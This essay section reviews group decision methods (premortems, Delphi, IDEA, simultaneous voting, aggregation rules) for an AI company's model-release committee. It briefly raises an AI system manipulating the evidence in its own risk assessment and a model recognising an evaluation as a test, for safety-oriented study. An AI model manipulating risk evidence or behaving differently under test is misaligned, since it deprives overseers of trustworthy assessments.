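Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, studied dissenters who risk something by disagreeing. In each of 24 groups, three participants played senior staff and one played a junior, who believed the seniors' evaluation would affect the junior's pay. The instructions led the seniors to prefer a cautious option and the junior a bold one. Each group made one decision without a model and one with GPT-4o, which posted a counterargument after every eight messages. In half the groups, the junior could also send the model a private objection, which the model reworded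 and posted as its own.

The model's own counterarguments improved the atmosphere and made participants more satisfied. The private channel led juniors to take part more, but they felt less safe and less satisfied. In both cases satisfaction is a weak measure, and the final decisions matched the seniors' preferences about 80% of the time. An earlier study of a similar system, *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), quotes a junior who felt less isolated: "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion." Another participant thought the group might as well save its energy if the outcome would be the same either way.

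Neither of the 2026 experiments compared a model with a person who sincerely disagreed. Newer models can probably write better objections than GPT-4o or GPT-5, but that may not solve the problem Nemeth found, since everyone knows the model was told to object.

An AI company has a further problem if the critic is the model under review or a closely related model. Anthropic's policy warns that once AI systems do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment, they might manipulate the evidence. A company could reduce this danger by having another developer's model write its objections before the meeting. Each committee member could then read the list privately and mark any objection they found convincing. If they raised it in the meeting, the committee would hear it from someone who believed it.

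## Premortems: lower confidence is not the same as better forecasts

In a premortem, every committee member assumes that the plan has already failed and writes down why. This makes all of them critics at once, whereas appointing a devil's advocate leaves the others free to keep defending the launch. The psychologist Gary Klein wrote in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007) that the exercise reduces the "damn-the-torpedoes attitude" of people who are "overinvested" in a project. That would make it a natural choice for a team judging its own model.

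Several experiments have found that premortems lower people's confidence in a plan, but none reported whether people's forecasts became more accurate.

### Klein's procedure

The exercise begins after the team has heard a briefing on the plan. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Working alone for the next few minutes, everyone writes down every reason they can think of for the failure, including those they would normally not mention for fear of being impolitic. The leader then goes round the table, starting with the project manager, and each person reads out one new reason until the team has recorded them all. After the session, the project manager reviews the list for ways to strengthen the plan.

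*Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification* (Energy Facility Contractors Group, 2017) describes some practical rules that contractors at US Department of Energy sites have added. Nobody may talk during the writing, which can last 20 minutes. The facilitator moves on when fewer than a fifth of the team are writing at the same time. The team can invite a "wild card", an experienced person with no direct connection to the project. At the end, each member places three sticky notes on the risks that worry them most.

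At an AI company, the chair might open like this: "It is six months after the launch. Last week we withdrew the model, because criminals had used it to shut down the computers of a hospital chain." After ten minutes of silent writing, the list might include these reasons:

| Imagined cause of the failure | What the company could do before launch |
|---|---|
| We tuned the filters on the same prompts that we later used to test them | Repeat the test with new prompts |
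| The alert came on a Saturday, and the engineer on call had no authority to cut off access | Give on-call staff that authority |
| The attackers split each harmful request into parts that looked harmless | Ask outside testers to try it, and delay the launch if it works |
| The attackers were unusually skilled | Very little |

Writing alone and then taking turns should help with hidden profiles, because a person who is the only one to know of a warning sign no longer has to find the right moment to speak. Klein gives an example from a project to supply algorithms to military planners. A team member who had said nothing during a long kickoff meeting pointed out in the premortem that one algorithm would take hours to run on the laptops in the field. It turned out that the developers already had a much faster shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it.

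The exercise also changes what earns people respect. Raising problems at the start of a project can seem disloyal, according to McKinsey Quarterly, but in a premortem a person who can't think of one looks unhelpful. McDermott (2023), who attended one of Klein's sessions as a new graduate, recalled feeling pressure to say something insightful in order to belong. That pressure gets quiet people talking, but it may also lead them to invent clever reasons for failure that they don't believe. Charlan Nemeth's experiments suggest that listeners discount criticism when they know someone asked for it, and in a premortem the leader has asked for all of it. The sticky notes help by showing which reasons people take seriously.

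### The 30% claim

Klein's article cites one piece of research for the method, a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington on prospective hindsight, or imagining that a future event has already happened. Klein wrote that prospective hindsight "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%".

Many people have repeated the figure. EFCOG told its members that the technique increased the ability to identify risks by up to 30%, and *A Brief Guide to Designing and Evaluating Human-Centered Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) gives AI developers much the same number.

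Collins points out in *The premortem* that Mitchell and her colleagues compared people who imagined that an event had certainly happened with people who considered that it might happen, and counted the reasons each group gave. Certainty increased the number of reasons by about 30%, but the researchers did not assess how good the reasons were, so the experiment does not support the word "correctly" in Klein's sentence.

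Suppose a release committee would ordinarily list ten ways a launch could go wrong, four of which are real weaknesses, and with a premortem it lists 13. If six of the 13 are real, the committee has found two more weaknesses. If only four are real, it has found no more weaknesses and has three more false leads to investigate before the launch date. The 1989 result is consistent with both outcomes.

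### Confidence after a premortem

In an early direct test, *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) had 178 university students assess a lockdown plan for an H1N1 influenza epidemic. The five conditions included a premortem, a list of pros and cons, and a list of cons alone. Collins reports that confidence in the plan fell about twice as far after the premortem as after either kind of list.

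The comparison with the list of cons is informative because both groups thought only about what was wrong with the plan. Confidence fell further in the premortem group, which suggests that hearing that the plan *has* failed has an effect beyond that of looking for faults. But that effect may not be insight. Heath and Gonzalez found that people who built a case for their own position became more confident in it. In a premortem, people build a case for failure, so failure may come to seem more likely however good the plan is. Some students may also have lowered their ratings because they could guess what the researchers expected.

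The students then proposed solutions, and confidence rose again, most in the premortem group. That group's confidence had fallen the most, so the rise isn't surprising, but it is a warning for anyone who uses the exercise to make a committee more cautious. After an hour discussing problems and then remedies, the members could be roughly as confident as before, even though nobody has tested any of the remedies.

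In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) asked 53 students to evaluate a university's plan to respond to a possible security breach by giving everyone five days to change their email password. One group imagined that the plan had failed completely, another imagined that it had succeeded completely (a "promortem"), and a control group did an unrelated task. Students rated their confidence from 0 to 100 before and after these tasks. Confidence fell more in the premortem group than in the other two. *Premortem* reports an effect of 0.81 standard deviations, which is large, but with so few students in each group, the true effect could easily be half that.

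In a second experiment with 43 students, confidence did not differ significantly between people who did the premortem alone and people who did it in a group. The researchers took this as a sign that working in a group did no harm. However, with about 21 people per condition, the experiment was more likely to miss a real difference of half a standard deviation than to detect it. A company can reasonably let staff do premortems at their own desks, since there's no good evidence that this works worse, but the question is still open.

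None of these students had made the plan they were judging. Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2021), in *Problems with Premortems*, came closer to studying an invested team by having people forecast their own results. In four studies, 2,345 participants predicted basketball playoffs or fantasy football, set themselves a health goal, or tried to solve anagrams. They earned money for doing well in all but the health study. Some imagined a bad result and gave reasons for it. Depending on the study, others imagined a good result or one that could be either, or did no exercise.

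The premortem reduced confidence, especially compared with imagining success. Participants who did a premortem also blamed the failure more on things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather, and less on their own skill or effort. They were no more or less likely than other participants to take a later chance to improve their results, for instance by doing research or revising a prediction.

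An invested team might do the same, because it is much easier to write "the attackers were unusually skilled" than "we tuned the filters on the test prompts", particularly if the person who tuned them is in the room. This may not matter much for a forecast, since skilled attackers belong in the estimate as much as careless engineers do, but it matters a great deal for improving the model. The chair could ask each person for at least one cause in the company's work and one in their own, though nobody seems to have tested whether that helps.

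The basketball and football predictions had real outcomes, so the researchers could have checked whether the premortem improved accuracy. Their summary covers confidence, blame and action but gives no result for accuracy.

### Finding risks and making better plans

The case for premortems looks stronger when researchers measure the quality of the work instead of how people feel about it. In *How to Catch a Black Swan*, Gallop compared premortems with brainstorming. Collins reports that 101 experienced programme managers and engineers worked in teams of four to six on a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact. Each team had 45 minutes to identify risks and recommend changes.

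A panel of senior faculty then scored the results without knowing which method each team had used. The premortem teams found significantly more risks that were both creative and plausible, and recommended better changes to the plan.

Gallop took the scenario from a real project that had run into serious and unexpected problems, and the premortem teams were better at naming those problems. This encouraging result comes closest, in the research on people, to checking the reasons in a premortem against reality. But it covers only one project and at most 25 teams, and teams got no credit for naming a real risk that happened not to strike. The participants also had no stake in the torpedo, so the result shows that premortems help experienced people look for problems, but not that they help people who would rather not find any.

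*Premortem light* (2016) describes an experiment in which 48 students training as army officers at Michigan Tech completed six unfamiliar field challenges in small teams. Each team used a shortened premortem for half of the challenges and its usual way of checking a plan for the rest. With the premortem, the teams made better plans, got stuck on one idea less often and made fewer errors, without taking longer overall.

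In this study, the cadets did better at the task itself, which none of the confidence experiments showed. But they carried out each plan immediately and had good reason to want it to be sound, and nobody asked them to decide whether to attempt the challenge.

Evidence from real projects covers a longer period but is weaker. EFCOG reviewed 39 premortems from almost eight years at the Savannah River Site, a nuclear facility in South Carolina. The sessions took about three hours, and participants identified 1,232 risks in total, an average of 32 per session. Project teams eventually entered 425 risks in their official registers, of which 313 (74%) came from premortems and the rest from later reviews.

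EFCOG's figures can't establish its conclusion that the technique finds risks far more efficiently than others do. The premortem came first, so it was credited with every risk that any method would have found. There was no comparison group, and EFCOG did not check which risks later caused trouble. The remaining 26% is perhaps more useful to a safety committee. Even with the people who knew the project best in the room, the premortem missed about a quarter of the registered risks, perhaps partly because, as EFCOG notes, the teams knew more by the time of the later reviews.

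### When a fall in confidence improves a forecast

Imagine a committee that puts the chance of a model running for three months without a serious incident at 97%. It holds a premortem, and its estimate drops to 75%. Whether that is an improvement depends on the true figure, as the Brier score (where lower is better) makes clear. If the true chance is 70%, the expected score at the first estimate is

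0.7 × 0.3 + (0.97 − 0.7)² = 0.21 + 0.073 = 0.283.

The same calculation gives the other three results:

| True chance of safe operation | Expected score at 97% | Expected score at 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.283 | 0.213 |
| 90% | 0.095 | 0.113 |

In the first row, the premortem corrected most of the committee's optimism. In the second, it replaced a forecast that was 7 points too high with one that was 15 points too low. The members would have had the same experience in both cases, and would probably have thought the exercise worthwhile each time.

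The lower estimate is closer to the truth only if the true figure is below 86%, the midpoint between the two estimates. A 22-point fall in confidence therefore helps only if the committee was more than 11 points too optimistic. A company that has never scored its forecasts doesn't know whether its committee was that far off.

Even a team that is far too optimistic may not need a premortem to correct its average forecast. Suppose half of a company's models have a 70% chance of being safe and the other half have a 90% chance. A committee that always says 97% can expect an average score of 0.189, where lower is better. If a premortem brings its forecast down to 75% every time, the score improves to 0.163. But the chief executive could get 0.160 without a premortem by subtracting 17 points from the committee's forecast. To do better, the committee has to identify the worse models. If it could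 do so perfectly, its score would be 0.150, and it would also know which launches to delay.

To improve forecasts, a premortem needs to lower confidence more for a bad plan than for a good one. The experiments on the epidemic and the passwords can't show whether it does, because everyone in each experiment judged the same plan. Researchers could easily test this by giving half the participants a sound plan and the other half a version with a serious flaw, then checking whether the premortem widened the gap in confidence between the two groups. If confidence fell by the same amount in both, the premortem would not have helped participants tell the sound plan from the flawed one.

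### Premortems by language models

One study did score premortem forecasts against real outcomes, but the forecasters were language models. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, gave four models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 100 yes-or-no questions about events such as bankruptcies and rocket launches. They compared 37 instructions with a plain request for a probability. The premortem improved the average Brier score by 0.008, from a little over 0.2. The difference was not statistically significant, and its margin of error ran from an improvement of about 0.019 to a slight worsening. In a second round with six models, a premortem combined with an instruction to imagine different scenarios worsened the score by 0.004, a difference that chance could also easily explain.

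The models did not become more cautious either. Their forecasts averaged 15.4 percentage points from 50% with the premortem, compared with 13.4 points without it. One reason may be the wording, which seems to have had the models imagine both that the event had happened and that it had not. In Klein's version, participants imagine only that the plan has failed.

The result can't show what a premortem would do for people who have been holding back their doubts, because a language model has no career to protect or colleagues to offend. It is evidence about whether imagining an outcome in itself improves probability estimates, and any improvement for these models was small.

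Newer work raises a related doubt about whether models can list the right reasons in advance. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, asked models to name the factual questions a forecast would depend on. They then had models make the same forecast many times and checked which facts the forecasts disagreed about. The two lists overlapped less than randomly shuffled lists would have. Before one basketball game, for instance, a model predicted that free throws would be decisive, but its forecasts differed over whether one team had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier match.

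People may be better than models at predicting what will change their minds, and forecasts can disagree on a question that doesn't decide the outcome. Still, the item about free throws is the kind of sensible, general worry that could fill a premortem list. A committee could list thirty such worries and miss the one test result that should alarm it.

### Fixing faults instead of forecasting

Supporters of premortems can answer that these objections miss the purpose, which is to improve the plan. *The Premortem* (Adam Smith, Esq., 2017) quotes Daniel Kahneman's guess that a premortem would not usually make people abandon a plan they were about to adopt, but would probably lead them to make useful changes to it. Kahneman called the exercise "low-cost, high-payoff".

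On this view, an inaccurate forecast during the exercise hardly matters. If a model has a 70% chance of running safely, and the premortem leads someone to repair a weakness and raise that chance to 90%, the improvement is worth far more to the company than a better Brier score. The repair also raises the correct forecast, so a committee that remains pessimistic afterward is underconfident.

This is a good answer for a team designing its safeguards, but a weaker one for a committee deciding whether to launch. Koller and Lovallo, who write about corporate decisions, place the premortem after the decision to go ahead and say that it isn't meant to change that decision. They think this improves people's incentives, presumably because people can name a risk without threatening the project. In a release meeting, every risk listed is a possible reason to stop, so people who want the launch have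 a motive to keep quiet. EFCOG also advises holding the exercise early, before the team has committed itself and while naming a risk sounds less like blaming a colleague. An AI company could hold a premortem when it starts building the safeguards, months before anyone has a launch date to defend.

Who handles the list also matters. Klein gives it to the project manager, whereas Koller and Lovallo want neither the chief executive nor the project's champion to run the session. Koller and Lovallo's advice is safer for an invested team, since the project manager can quietly drop the items that would take a month to address.

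If the committee does use a premortem for the launch decision itself, Klein's later "Double-Barreled" version, which he teaches in ShadowBox Training's *The Power of Pre-mortems*, may suit it better because it also covers the risk of doing nothing. Members might first imagine that they released the model and regretted it, then that they held it back and regretted that. This would make the exercise less one-sided, though a team invested in the release may find it too easy to imagine regretting a delay.

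A company could test whether premortems find faults that other reviews miss, though comparing launches with and without them would take too long. If premortems cut the share of launches with a serious fault from 30% to 20%, the company would need about 290 launches of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Planting the faults would be quicker. Engineers could build a practice system with ten known weaknesses, such as a filter that doesn't work in Portuguese, and randomly assign teams to a premortem or an ordinary review of the same length. If ordinary reviews found 40% of the faults and premortems found 55%, about 17 teams per method would be enough, or somewhat more because a team that finds one fault is more likely to find others. The company should also count false alarms and check a month later which faults the teams had fixed. Practice teams would not have spent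 a year on the system, so the company would learn more about the method than about the effect of investment. To learn more about investment, it could plant a few faults in real projects before the final safety checks.

To learn from real launches, a team has to keep its premortem lists so that it can check after an incident whether anyone had predicted it. Some users of premortems prefer not to keep them. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), who ran premortems in the US government, worried that leaks could undermine support for a strategy and that some participants would use the exercise to weaken or delay it. They therefore worked in a small trusted group and kept no written record. An AI company's lawyers may well recommend the same, because a page headed "why our model caused a disaster" would look very bad in court.

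## Collecting private estimates before and after the discussion

A premortem gives a committee a list of ways a model could fail, but the chief executive also needs to know how likely failure is. If the chair has members give their estimates aloud, the first answer may influence all the others. Several methods avoid this by having people write down their estimates before they hear anyone else's.

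In the simplest method, a nominal group, the members never talk, and someone combines their separate estimates with a formula. This keeps the judgments independent but prevents members from learning from one another. The nominal group technique, Delphi and the IDEA protocol try to combine independent judgment with shared information. They collect private estimates, let information pass between members and then collect private estimates again.

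### One round of each method

Suppose seven reviewers have to estimate the chance that a new model causes a severe failure within six months of launch.

*Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets* (Graefe and Armstrong, 2010) describes the nominal group technique, which includes a discussion despite its name. The reviewers each write an estimate alone, then meet to discuss the question freely. Afterwards they separate and write final estimates, which don't have to match what the group seemed to agree on. The group's answer combines these final estimates, for example by taking their median (the middle value).

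In the Delphi method, which dates from the 1950s, the reviewers never meet. Each sends a facilitator an estimate, comments and often a range. The facilitator circulates all of this without names, along with the average, and the reviewers send new estimates. After two or more rounds, the facilitator combines the final estimates. Because the estimates are circulated without names, a reviewer can move from 2% to 10% without the other reviewers seeing who backed down.

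IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. It is a modified Delphi that allows open discussion:

1. **Investigate.** Each reviewer studies the question alone, then privately writes the lowest plausible probability, the highest, and a best estimate, with reasons. The best estimate comes last so that it doesn't anchor the other two.
2. **Discuss.** The facilitator shows the reviewers all the estimates, and they question one another's evidence and clear up differences in how they read the question. They do not have to agree.
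3. **Estimate.** Each reviewer makes a second estimate, which the others never see under a name.
4. **Aggregate.** The facilitator combines the second estimates with a formula.

*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) gives a good example of why a group should discuss its estimates before combining them with a formula. Participants forecast the average number of crown-of-thorns starfish that surveyors would count per two-minute tow along one part of the Great Barrier Reef. The facilitator asked people with especially high or low estimates to explain them. One participant, who had written 60, said this was a mistake and changed it to 0.6. Another had misjudged where the reef was and lowered an estimate to 4. The true figure was 0.14. Left uncorrected, the 60 alone would have added 6 to the average of a group of ten.

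Hemming and colleagues suspected that the reef participants had relied too heavily on the past data they received at the start, and recommended holding such data back until the discussion. The hidden-profile experiments instead support presenting all the evidence before the discussion, and even the reef participants changed their best estimates after it on only about three of 13 questions.

### How accurate the methods are

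The usual evidence for Delphi is a 1999 review by Gene Rowe and George Wright. Graefe and Armstrong report that five studies in the review found Delphi more accurate than unstructured discussion, one found it less accurate and two were ties. After they removed two studies that had not measured the accuracy of numerical estimates, Delphi had a fairly small lead of three studies to one, still with two ties.

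In their own experiment, 227 students worked in 44 groups, 11 for each of four methods. The fourth method was a prediction market, in which people trade contracts whose payout depends on the right answer, and the price serves as the group's estimate. Every group estimated ten factual percentages, such as the share of Americans who were 65 or older in 2000.

| Method | Average error, in percentage points |
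|---|---|
| Delphi | 5.62 |
| Nominal group technique | 5.92 |
| Prediction market | 7.07 |
| Ordinary meeting | 7.21 |

The ranking favors structured methods, but the overall differences were not statistically significant. Armstrong supported such methods, and in 2007 he, Green and Graefe had called traditional meetings "inefficient and ineffective" for forecasting.

Graefe and Armstrong think that ordinary meetings would do worse in a real organisation, where members know different things and some manage others. That is plausible, but their experiment had neither feature. Delphi was the only method significantly more accurate than averaging its members' prior individual estimates. On questions like those in the experiment, a company would get much of the benefit from collecting and averaging private estimates, even if the discussion added little.

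The reef study supports the same conclusion. Of its 76 participants, 58 completed both rounds, in eight groups. Before discussion, the typical individual had an error score of 0.042 (lower is better) and the typical group average had a score of 0.031. After discussion, the typical group average's score fell to 0.027. Six groups became more accurate and two became less accurate. Participants also gave ranges that should have contained the truth 80% of the time. The typical group's ranges did so 69% of the time before discussion and 77% afterwards.

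In *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, Hanea, Burgman and colleagues report on IDEA groups that competed in the same forecasting tournament as the Good Judgment Project. Over four years, 150 people answered at least one of 155 questions about world events. Among those whose accuracy changed after discussion, most improved, and people who commented more and shared more sources scored better. Participants also became more confident, but the more active ones were not noticeably more confident than the others. The researchers therefore suspected that the extra confidence came from seeing other people's ranges rather than from the arguments.

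Discussion could have made members' errors more alike, which would weaken the case for averaging their estimates. *Classical meets modern in the IDEA protocol for structured expert judgement* found that the loss of independence was modest and that gains in accuracy made up for it. *Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement* (Hanea, Wintle and colleagues, 2016) found that IDEA did well against a plain average of forecasts and a prediction market.

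Neither the reef study nor the tournament study had a control group that estimated twice without talking, so the improvement might have come from a second look at the question. *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) included that comparison. The researchers asked 5,180 people at a public event eight questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People answered alone, discussed four of the questions in groups of five, with one minute to agree on each answer, and then answered all eight alone again. The second attempt reduced the error of the crowd's average by less than 3% on the questions they had not discussed, and by much more on the questions they had.

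The average of four groups' agreed answers had 49% less error than the average of 1,400 people's first answers. But one or two groups did no better than the separate estimates of their five or ten members. Discussion had made answers more alike within each group but more different between groups, so averaging several groups' answers could partly cancel out their errors. Averaging people's private second answers was generally more accurate still, especially if each person came from a different group.

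A company with twenty suitable reviewers could therefore hold four small meetings instead of one large one. This would help less if all four panels shared a bias. Suppose each panel's estimate is 5 percentage points too low on average, with a standard deviation of 8 points. The typical error of one panel is √(5² + 8²), or about 9.4 points. Averaging four independent panels reduces it to √(5² + 4²), or about 6.4, but no number of panels drawn from the same invested team will bring it below 5.

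### Voting in turn and voting at once

The US Food and Drug Administration's advisory committees are panels of outside experts that recommend whether the agency should approve new drugs and medical devices. Unusually for committees, they publish their discussions, and they changed their voting procedure on a single date. Before August 2007, members voted aloud one after another and gave their reasons as they went. Since then, they have voted simultaneously, usually by pressing buttons, and explained their votes only after the count.

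*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* analysed the transcripts of 563 meetings from 1999 to 2016. The share of unanimous votes fell from about 45% to 26%. After adjustment for differences in the products, questions and members, the estimated fall was smaller, from 44.5% to 32.1%.

The obvious explanation is that later voters had been copying earlier ones. Newham and Midjord (2019), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, estimated that around half of panelists were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way. On average, about 9% of votes cast in turn went against the panelist's own assessment. The second figure is much lower because a panelist who is willing to follow earlier votes only has to go against their own assessment when the two conflict.

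Nobody can observe what a panelist privately thought, so these figures depend on a model. A poster about the research, also titled *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, says the model includes members who rely only on their own assessment and members who also take earlier votes into account. Because earlier voters gave their reasons aloud, some who followed them may simply have heard a good argument. The estimate also relies on comparing votes before and after the change in procedure, so anything else that changed at the same time could distort it.

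*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* found that discussions after 2007 covered more topics, that members directed more of their questions to one another, and that speaking time was more equal. The study attributed just over half of the fall in unanimity to the broader discussion. Its explanation is that members who will not see anyone else's vote have more reason to find out beforehand what their colleagues know. Cause and effect are hard to separate, since a committee that is already divided may also discuss more topics. But the explanation suggests that a chair should announce at the start of a release meeting that everyone will write down a numerical estimate privately at the end.

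Recommendations may have improved too. Among drugs that the committees recommended and the agency approved, the share later withdrawn for safety or effectiveness reasons fell from 8.6% (6 of 70) to 3.4% (5 of 145). Among those approved without the agency's most serious warning label, the share that later received one fell from 32.6% to 8.8%. The committees recommended a slightly larger share of drugs than before, so they had not simply become stricter.

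Later drugs had been on the market for less time, however, so problems had less time to appear. When the researchers allowed for this, the fall in new warnings remained significant but the fall in withdrawals did not. The voting procedure is a likely cause of the improvement, but this is not proven, because all the committees changed procedure at once, leaving no comparison group, and the agency was also tightening its conflict-of-interest rules.

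Whoever speaks first can still influence a simultaneous vote. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* examined divided votes on one medical-device panel from 1997 to 2005, where a member's seat determined when they spoke. Members who spoke later were more likely to be in the minority, even in meetings where everyone voted at once. Early speakers may have won over colleagues before the later ones spoke. A release committee can collect first estimates before anyone speaks and draw lots for the speaking order.

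### Seven reviewers and a limit of 5%

Suppose the seven reviewers privately put the chance of a severe failure at 2%, 2%, 3%, 3%, 5%, 15% and 30%. The company will release the model only if their combined estimate is below 5%.

| Rule for combining the estimates | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 3% | Release |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 5.2% | Do not release |
| Mean | 8.6% | Do not release |

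To find the geometric mean of the odds, the facilitator converts each probability *p* to odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplies the seven odds together and takes the seventh root. The resulting odds are about 0.055, which correspond to a probability of 0.055/1.055, or 5.2%.

All three rules are reasonable, but they lead to different decisions from the same seven numbers. An executive who picks the rule after seeing the estimates is in effect picking the decision, so the company has to set both the rule and the limit in advance.

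Each rule has a weakness. The median would still be 3% if the two most worried reviewers had both said 90%. The mean is very sensitive to one alarmed reviewer. If the person at 30% had said 100%, the mean would have risen from 8.6% to 18.6%. The geometric mean of the odds is similarly sensitive to one extremely confident reviewer. If one of the reviewers at 2% had said 0.001%, the geometric mean would have fallen from 5.2% to 1.8%, while the mean would have fallen only to 8.3%. This is a serious drawback for an invested team, whose most likely error is too much confidence in safety.

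Research on real forecasts is too thin to identify the best rule for combining estimates in release decisions. In *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures*, Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021) tested many rules on three sets of forecasts. Most performed about equally well, and most did better than the plain mean or median. However, their data included forecasts of whether scientific findings would replicate, which is very different from estimating the risk of a rare disaster. The mean does at least ensure that a worried minority affects the result.

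Before anyone applies a rule, the reviewers at 15% and 30% should explain their estimates, because they may have misunderstood the question or may know something the others don't. If both had counted brief outages as severe failures, they might lower their estimates to 3% and 4%. If instead the reviewer at 30% demonstrates a way around the main safeguard, she might stay at 30% while the other six move to 12%, 15%, 15%, 20%, 20% and 25%.

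| What the explanation reveals | Median | Geometric mean of the odds | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two had misread the question | 3% | 3.0% | 3.1% |
| One had found a way around the safeguard | 20% | 18.9% | 19.6% |

In either case, the choice of rule no longer affects the decision. The original mean of 8.6% would have been much too high in the first case and much too low in the second. If the explanations change nobody's mind, the disagreement is real, and the rule fixed in advance has to settle it.

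The reviewers who estimated 2% should explain their reasoning too. Their confidence may depend on an evaluation that the model could have recognised as a test, and a chair who questions only the worried reviewers implies that only their view needs defending.

### Diluting the one person who knows

One objection to averaging is that the reviewer at 30% may be right and the other six wrong. If the others had all said 3%, the mean would be 6.9%, less than a quarter of her figure. The discussion is meant to give her a chance to persuade them, but she may be unable to prove her point in an hour, or her colleagues may discount it.

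Giving more weight to the most distinguished expert is a poor solution. In the reef study, neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise meaningfully predicted accuracy, and the most accurate participants were not the ones their peers had recommended. Combining all 58 people's estimates was no better than combining those of a typical group of five to nine, so a larger group wouldn't have helped either.

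A record of past forecasts is a better guide. Hanea, Burgman and their co-authors cite an analysis of 73 professional studies in which weighting experts by past performance beat weighting them equally in 54. However, Hanea and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that this evidence comes from estimates of quantities, and that measuring someone's skill with probabilities takes many more test questions. A company that scores its reviewers' forecasts of small, frequent failures could collect enough forecasts over several launches to measure that skill, though skill at predicting jailbreaks may not extend to predicting catastrophes.

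Until then, the company can reduce the damage by showing the chief executive all seven estimates and the reasons for them, not just the average. It could also decide in advance that any estimate above, say, three times the limit will delay the launch until someone outside the team has checked the reason for it. In the example, that would apply only to the reviewer at 30%. The rule would cause some needless delays, and a reviewer who wanted to stop the launch could exploit it, so the check should cover her evidence as well as her number.

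### Anonymity and accountability

Anonymity protects a junior engineer who disagrees with a vice-president, but it also protects a careless reviewer who submits an estimate without reading the file. If a launch goes wrong, the board may reasonably want to know who thought it was safe.

Members of the drug committees vote privately, and after the count each member's vote goes into the official record under their name. This prevents copying while keeping members accountable, but it may not protect employees as well as it does outside experts. An engineer may lower her risk estimate if she knows that her manager will read it.

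A company could instead give the names only to someone with no authority over the reviewers' pay or promotion, such as the secretary of the board's safety committee. That person could score the forecasts, ask careless reviewers for their reasons and give the executives the estimates without names. In a group of seven, colleagues will still often guess who wrote what, particularly if only one person has been worrying about cyberattacks for months. The facilitator could make guessing a little harder by rewriting the comments in neutral language.

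### Delphi and confidence in AI safety cases

Researchers have begun to apply these methods to AI risk, though not yet to an actual release decision. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) adopts IDEA and explicitly allows experts to disagree at the end. In its first step, each expert receives the full risk model and the background information before giving a number.

In a companion effort, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), nine cybersecurity experts estimated how the risk of AI-assisted attacks would change with a model's abilities. One scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses, had ten risk factors at five levels of ability, so each expert had to supply 50 best guesses, with ranges and written reasons, for that scenario alone. Because this takes so much work, a release committee would have to choose a few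 questions that could change its decision.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, proposed using Delphi to put probabilities on the separate claims in a safety case. They examined a small part of an argument that a model lacked the ability to cause serious harm through cyberattacks. That part had seven components, all of which had to hold. If the components are independent, 95% confidence in the whole requires about 99.3% confidence in each, because 0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95. Reviewers who are 95% sure of each component should be only about 70% sure of the whole, which a committee can easily miss if it approves the claims one at a time.

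The researchers' Delphi panel consisted of 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024, in roles such as economist and policy analyst. On 100 forecasting questions, the panel was better calibrated than the forecasters on the website Metaculus. The researchers then asked it about possible flaws in the safety case, and it estimated a 66% chance that evaluators would bias their tests under pressure and a 67% chance that developers' incentives would discourage them from shutting a model down.

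These answers varied little when the researchers repeated the procedure, but that shows only that the method is consistent. Fifty copies of one model have learned from the same data and will share many of its errors, much like fifty people who have read the same report. The procedure also gave more weight to simulated experts whose estimates changed least between rounds, which in a human committee would favor members who refused to listen to the others.

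Companies may still want simulated panels because human experts are scarce. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, notes that few people understand both AI development and the particular harms in question, and that consulting them is expensive. It recommends using simulated experts only within a structured process like those used with human experts. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) develops language-model panels for estimating risk, and cites an earlier study in which models' ratings of scenarios agreed only moderately with people's. A company that adds such a panel should keep the panel's figures sealed until the human reviewers have written down their own.
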